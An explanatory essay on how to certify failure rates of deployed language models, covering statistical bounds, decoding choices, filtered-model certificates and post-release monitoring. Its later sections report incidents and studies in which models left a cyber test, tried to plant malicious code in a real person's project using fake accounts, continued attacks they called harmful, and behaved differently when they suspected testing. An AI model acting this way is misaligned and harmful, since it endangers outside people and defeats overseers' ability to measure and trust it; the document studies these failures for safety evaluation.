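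The 0.03% applies to a prompt that fails in 1% of runs. An average failure rate of 1% can also come from one prompt in 100 that always fails while the rest never do, and in that case voting leaves the average at 1%. At worst, a vote of three raises the average failure rate by an eighth, because 3p² − 2p³ is never more than 1.125p, where p is a prompt's failure rate in a single run.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as "refund" and "deny", so it does not suit essays or long plans. In the clean test, each vote counts as one trial. Testing against a threshold of 10⁻⁶ then takes about 9 million runs, or $396,000 at 4.4 cents each.

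In the last row of the table, the software treats disagreement between samples as a warning. Before the agent denies a refund, the software samples the decision twice more from the same point and passes the case to a person unless all three samples are denials. On the bad prompts, all three are denials only 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and the average failure rate falls by more than two thirds. If a tenth of the retailer's 10 million yearly conversations reach a denial, and each extra sample costs as much as a full run, the extra samples cost $88,000 a year. This check would be useless with repeatable greedy decoding, because all three runs would always agree.

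A check outside the model can do better still. Hydari and Iqbal argue that software should validate an agent's actions and their details before carrying them out, especially where money, customers or security are at stake. If such a check caught 99% of wrongful denials on every kind of prompt, the sampled failure rate would fall from 0.07% to 0.0007%. A program that reads the log should catch nearly all violations of the rule that the agent must look up the order first. The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters much less than that hundredfold reduction, since their failure rates differ here by a factor of only 1.4.

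### Which uses should have a requirement

The case for greedy decoding is strongest when a system has a closed list of inputs. A form with five questions and ten possible answers to each allows 100,000 combinations. If the output is repeatable, an auditor can run every combination once, for $4,400 at the usual 4.4 cents a run, and show that none fails if the grader is right. The operator can then store the 100,000 answers and stop running the model. A regulator could reasonably require this wherever the list is short enough.

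Deterministic decoding also suits sorting free text into fixed categories, though the auditor can no longer test every input. Suppose a model gives one of two labels a probability of 90%, and labels with that probability are right 90% of the time. Greedy decoding is then wrong in 10% of such cases, while sampling is wrong in 18% because it sometimes picks the less likely label.

The most probable label may be the wrong one to act on. If a medical triage model gives some patients a 40% chance of having an emergency, greedy decoding dismisses all of them and sampling dismisses 60%. If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to raise the alarm whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds about 1%. That rule is deterministic but not greedy, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. A regulator should therefore ask for a fixed, documented and repeatable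 decision rule, and leave the operator to justify the threshold.

When a model drafts a letter or a case summary for a professional to approve, greedy decoding adds little. The important record is the text the professional saw and approved, so the operator should store both the draft and the final version. The auditor can certify the failure rate of the drafts at the deployed settings, but needs separate evidence about how many bad drafts the professionals catch.

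In open-ended conversation with the public, prompts are too varied to test exhaustively, and attackers can reword them. Deployers can get most of the benefits of a greedy-decoding rule, without raising the failure rate on bad prompts, by fixing and disclosing their settings, recording the seed where the provider offers one, and limiting retries.

The case for requiring greedy decoding is weakest for agents that act on the world, although their failures may be the most serious. Live data can lead an agent to act differently from one run to the next even if the model is repeatable, and greedy decoding may harm the long reasoning that agents depend on. A rule for agents should instead require complete logs and a check before any irreversible action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. If no program can decide whether such an action is safe, a person should approve it.

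## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters to policyholders. A draft fails if it promises a payment that the policy excludes. An auditor draws 50,000 requests independently from the insurer's records, runs each one once and sees no failures. The grader catches 90% of bad drafts. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is

3 / (0.9 × 50,000) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵

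or one draft in 15,000. The insurer produces 200,000 drafts a month, so the bound still permits about 13 failures a month, or 160 a year. The true number may be far lower, but the test gives the insurer no grounds to promise that.

At 4.4 cents a run, the test costs $2,200. To lower the permitted number of failures to one a month, the auditor would need about 670,000 clean runs, which would cost $29,000.

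These figures assume the 90% is exact. If the auditor inferred it from a test in which the grader caught all 36 known failures, and split the 5% error between the two claims as before, the bound rises to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 16 failures a month.

### What the certificate has to contain

A reader who sees only "failure rate below 6.7 × 10⁻⁵" has to guess the rest. Each entry below prevents a particular wrong guess.

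| Item | The insurer's entry | What a reader could wrongly assume without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Exact version and serving software | The bound covers the provider's newest model |
| System prompt | Full text | The bound survives a new instruction to sound more generous |
| Tools | Read-only access to policies | The bound covers an assistant that can also send letters |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0, no truncation | The bound holds at any temperature |
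| Prompt distribution | Staff requests about home insurance, January to June | The bound covers car insurance, or people trying to cause a failure |
| Unit of use | One draft | The bound applies to a finished letter |
| Grader and its error | Language model that catches 90% of bad drafts | The model never failed in the test |
| Prompts and runs | 50,000 prompts, one run each | Any 50,000 runs are equally good evidence |
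| Bound | Below 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per draft | The failure rate is zero |
| Confidence | 95% | The bound is certain |
| End of validity | Any change to the system or its use, or 12 months | The bound is permanent |

The unit of use matters because staff may ask for several drafts of one letter. With three drafts per letter, the chance that at least one is bad could be as high as 2 in 10,000.

The certificate needs to list the number of prompts and the number of runs separately. Running 50 prompts 1,000 times each also makes 50,000 runs, but without further assumptions would support a bound of only about 6%.

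### Adding a second check

The insurer now adds a program that checks every draft before it reaches the staff. The program misses 1% of planted errors in tests. If it also misses 1% of the model's own failures, the bound falls a hundredfold to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the number of failures permitted falls from 13 a month to about one every seven or eight months.

That calculation assumes that the program's misses are independent of the model's failures. Suppose a tenth of the bad drafts overlook an exclusion in an appendix, and the program never reads appendices. The program then misses at least that tenth, which could be as many as 1.3 failures a month. If every failure is of this kind, the program catches none of them and the bound stays at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

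To show at 95% confidence that the program misses less than 1% of bad drafts, the auditor needs to test it on 299 of them and see it catch every one. The model itself should have produced these drafts, but the clean test yielded none. The auditor can look for some with the search methods described earlier, although the failures that are easiest to provoke may also be the easiest to catch. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model and the program together as one system, which requires no independence assumption but takes 5 million clean runs for the lower bound.

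### Lumos: the prompt distribution as a program

The prompt distribution is the hardest entry in the certificate to write precisely. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written description with a short program in a language designed for specifying prompt distributions. The programmer builds a graph whose nodes are the ingredients of a prompt, sets the probabilities for choosing among them, and supplies templates that turn each choice into text or an image.

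In one example, each node in a graph is a harmful question, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The software picks a random path through the graph and asks the model the questions in that order, so each path is one conversation. Because the language draws every prompt independently, the software can apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to the results. Another auditor can rerun the program, or change one line of code and certify a slightly different claim.

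The guarantee covers the prompts that the program generates. Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, where the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90%. They also found, at 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This second result covers all the answers the model might give to a prompt, because they combined sampling over prompts with BEAVER, the two-sided tree method described earlier.

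Both results are lower bounds on the rates of very common failures, and such bounds need few runs. If a model fails in 96 of 100 runs, the two-sided 95% interval for its failure rate lies above 90%. If it never fails in 100 runs, the same method gives an upper bound of 3.6%, which would allow up to 7,200 bad drafts a month at the insurer. Lumos makes a claim easier to state and repeat, but it doesn't reduce the number of failure-free runs needed to support a claim about rare failures.

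A Lumos certificate also leaves out how often its prompts occur in use. If right turns in the rain make up 1% of a driving assistant's work, the result for Qwen-VL implies an average failure rate of at least 0.9% across all its work.

### C-SafeGen: a certificate for a filtered model

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a model together with a filter. A second model, the guardrail, checks the answer as the first model writes it. When the guardrail scores a statement as too risky, the software deletes it and samples another. If the answer makes no progress after many attempts, the software disturbs the model's stored calculations to get more varied text.

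To certify the result, the auditor runs N prompts and averages the guardrail's risk scores, which lie between 0 and 1. For an average score a, one of two formulas gives the upper bound b as the solution of

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ) / N

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The other formula uses the binomial distribution, and the software takes the lower of the two bounds. When every score is zero, the equation reduces to the clean-test formula and gives about 3/N. The method therefore avoids the enormous sample sizes that "Bounding the Black Box" would need. With an average score of 5% over 1,000 prompts, the bound is just under 7%, compared with 8.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

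The proof limits only the average risk over prompts, although the theorem as printed seems to limit the risk of each answer.

The average is also based on scores from the same guardrail that has already filtered the answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are failures, and a guardrail that gives only scores of 0 or 1 catches 90% of them. If the software replaces the caught answers with ones that pass, about 1.1% of the final answers are failures, and the guardrail scores all of those failures as safe. With enough runs, the certified risk would approach zero while the true rate stayed at about 1.1%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. An auditor should grade the final answers with a different model, or have people read a sample.

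Replacing only the last statement does not, in general, give the same mix of answers as discarding every unsafe answer and keeping the rest, although Kang and colleagues argue that their filter does this. Suppose half of all answers begin in a way that leads to an unsafe ending 99% of the time, and the other half are always safe. Discarding whole answers removes most of those with the dangerous beginning, while retrying only the ending leaves that beginning in half of the final answers. With a guardrail that misses one unsafe ending in ten, about 9% of the final answers are unsafe under the first method and 45% under the second. The certificate's arithmetic does not rely on the faulty argument, but the filter may be much less protective than that argument implies.

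Kang and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, and with suffixes optimised to defeat each model. They report that the bounds were close to the average scores on test prompts, and that every certified setting stayed below a target risk of 10%. That target is 1,500 times higher than the insurer's bound. A much lower target would also need a guardrail that scores harmless answers closer to zero. If even a perfectly harmless answer scored 0.001, no amount of sampling could bring the bound below 1 in 1,000.

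### Counting uses after release

Each monitored use of the released system is a further trial, but it counts only to the extent that someone would have noticed a failure. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of failures that the grader and the insurer's monitoring would catch, the bound after n₁ test runs and n₂ uses without an observed failure is

3 / (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)

This assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones and that uses are independent. For the insurer, with 200,000 uses a month:

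| Share of failures noticed in use | Bound after one clean month | Bound after six clean months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

An insurer that relies on complaints belongs near the bottom of the table, because few policyholders complain when they are promised too much money. The insurer can measure how well its staff catch bad drafts by planting some among the real ones, then removing any the staff miss before they are sent.

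As long as the insurer has seen no failures, it can lower the bound every month without increasing the chance of error. A model whose failure rate is above the new bound can pass only if it also got through the earlier months without a failure, so the new month doesn't give it a second chance. Certifying a model after a failure does give it a second chance, so the auditor needs to have reserved part of the 5% error allowance for this in advance.

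A certificate can remain valid after one failure. If staff find a single bad draft in the first month and would have noticed 90% of bad drafts, the ordinary 95% bound is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, still well below the certified 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. If they would have noticed only 10%, the bound rises to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high to support the original claim.

Monitoring can also miss failures when the search leaves out some of the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth because the scan left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

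The larger search is better evidence that no incident remains hidden, but reporting a rate of 4 in 481 million would be misleading because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to enter an outside system. The rate of 3 in 141,000 is about 2,500 times higher, and the true rate among runs with internet access may be higher still.

### When the system changes

A new model version, system prompt or tool invalidates the certificate, and the new system's count starts at zero. The rewording experiment suggests that even a small edit to the system prompt can matter.

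The insurer can run much of the new test on live requests. The old version keeps serving the staff while the new one drafts the same letters without showing them to the staff. At 200,000 requests a month, 50,000 hidden drafts take about a week and cost $2,200, the same as the original test. This works because a draft has no effect until someone uses it. An agent that makes payments would need a simulated environment instead.

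A certificate should expire even if the system stays the same, because requests change. A flood or a new kind of policy could bring in more letters of a kind that was rare in the sample.

### Turning an incident into a rate

Estimating a failure rate from an incident requires repeated runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the test and tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project, using fake accounts to push for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 10% to 36%. This estimate applies to a test with open internet access and the usual cyber safeguards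 switched off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run at AISI. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code. They then summarised the model's work so far using the software's standard method, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. They recorded whether it went on with the attack.

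Mythos 5 continued in every run when 16 edits indicated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

Every replay starts after the model has already planned the attack, so these are conditional rates that measure only the chance that it continues. As in splitting, the rate per task is the chance of reaching that point multiplied by the chance of continuing. If one task in 1,000 reached it and 12% of those continued, the attack would occur in about 1 task in 8,000.

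Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A developer therefore cannot support a certificate with a model's answers about what is acceptable.

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the task. These are the shares of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

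| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
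| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was not a one-off, but the 60% does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to invite this failure. The two zeros are also weak evidence, because with 100 scenarios the assumption-free upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, however many times each scenario is run. Obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 did not carry out the attack, so its rate could rise where the attack is easier.

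Models that recognise a test can bias measured failure rates in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, but later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. Until someone can separate the two, a certificate for the newer model should report how often it raises this suspicion as well as how often it fails.

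### How much evidence a low-risk claim has

A developer cannot wait for catastrophic failures to happen and count them, so it has to argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report claims, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent some of the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

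In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

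A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities expires when a more capable model arrives, even if the developer's training and monitoring stay the same. It is therefore much less durable than one that depends on tested safeguards.

The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

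METR had much more access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer and an outside reviewer can agree about the present danger but disagree about whether a warning condition has been met, so the certificate should name who decides when it is no longer valid.
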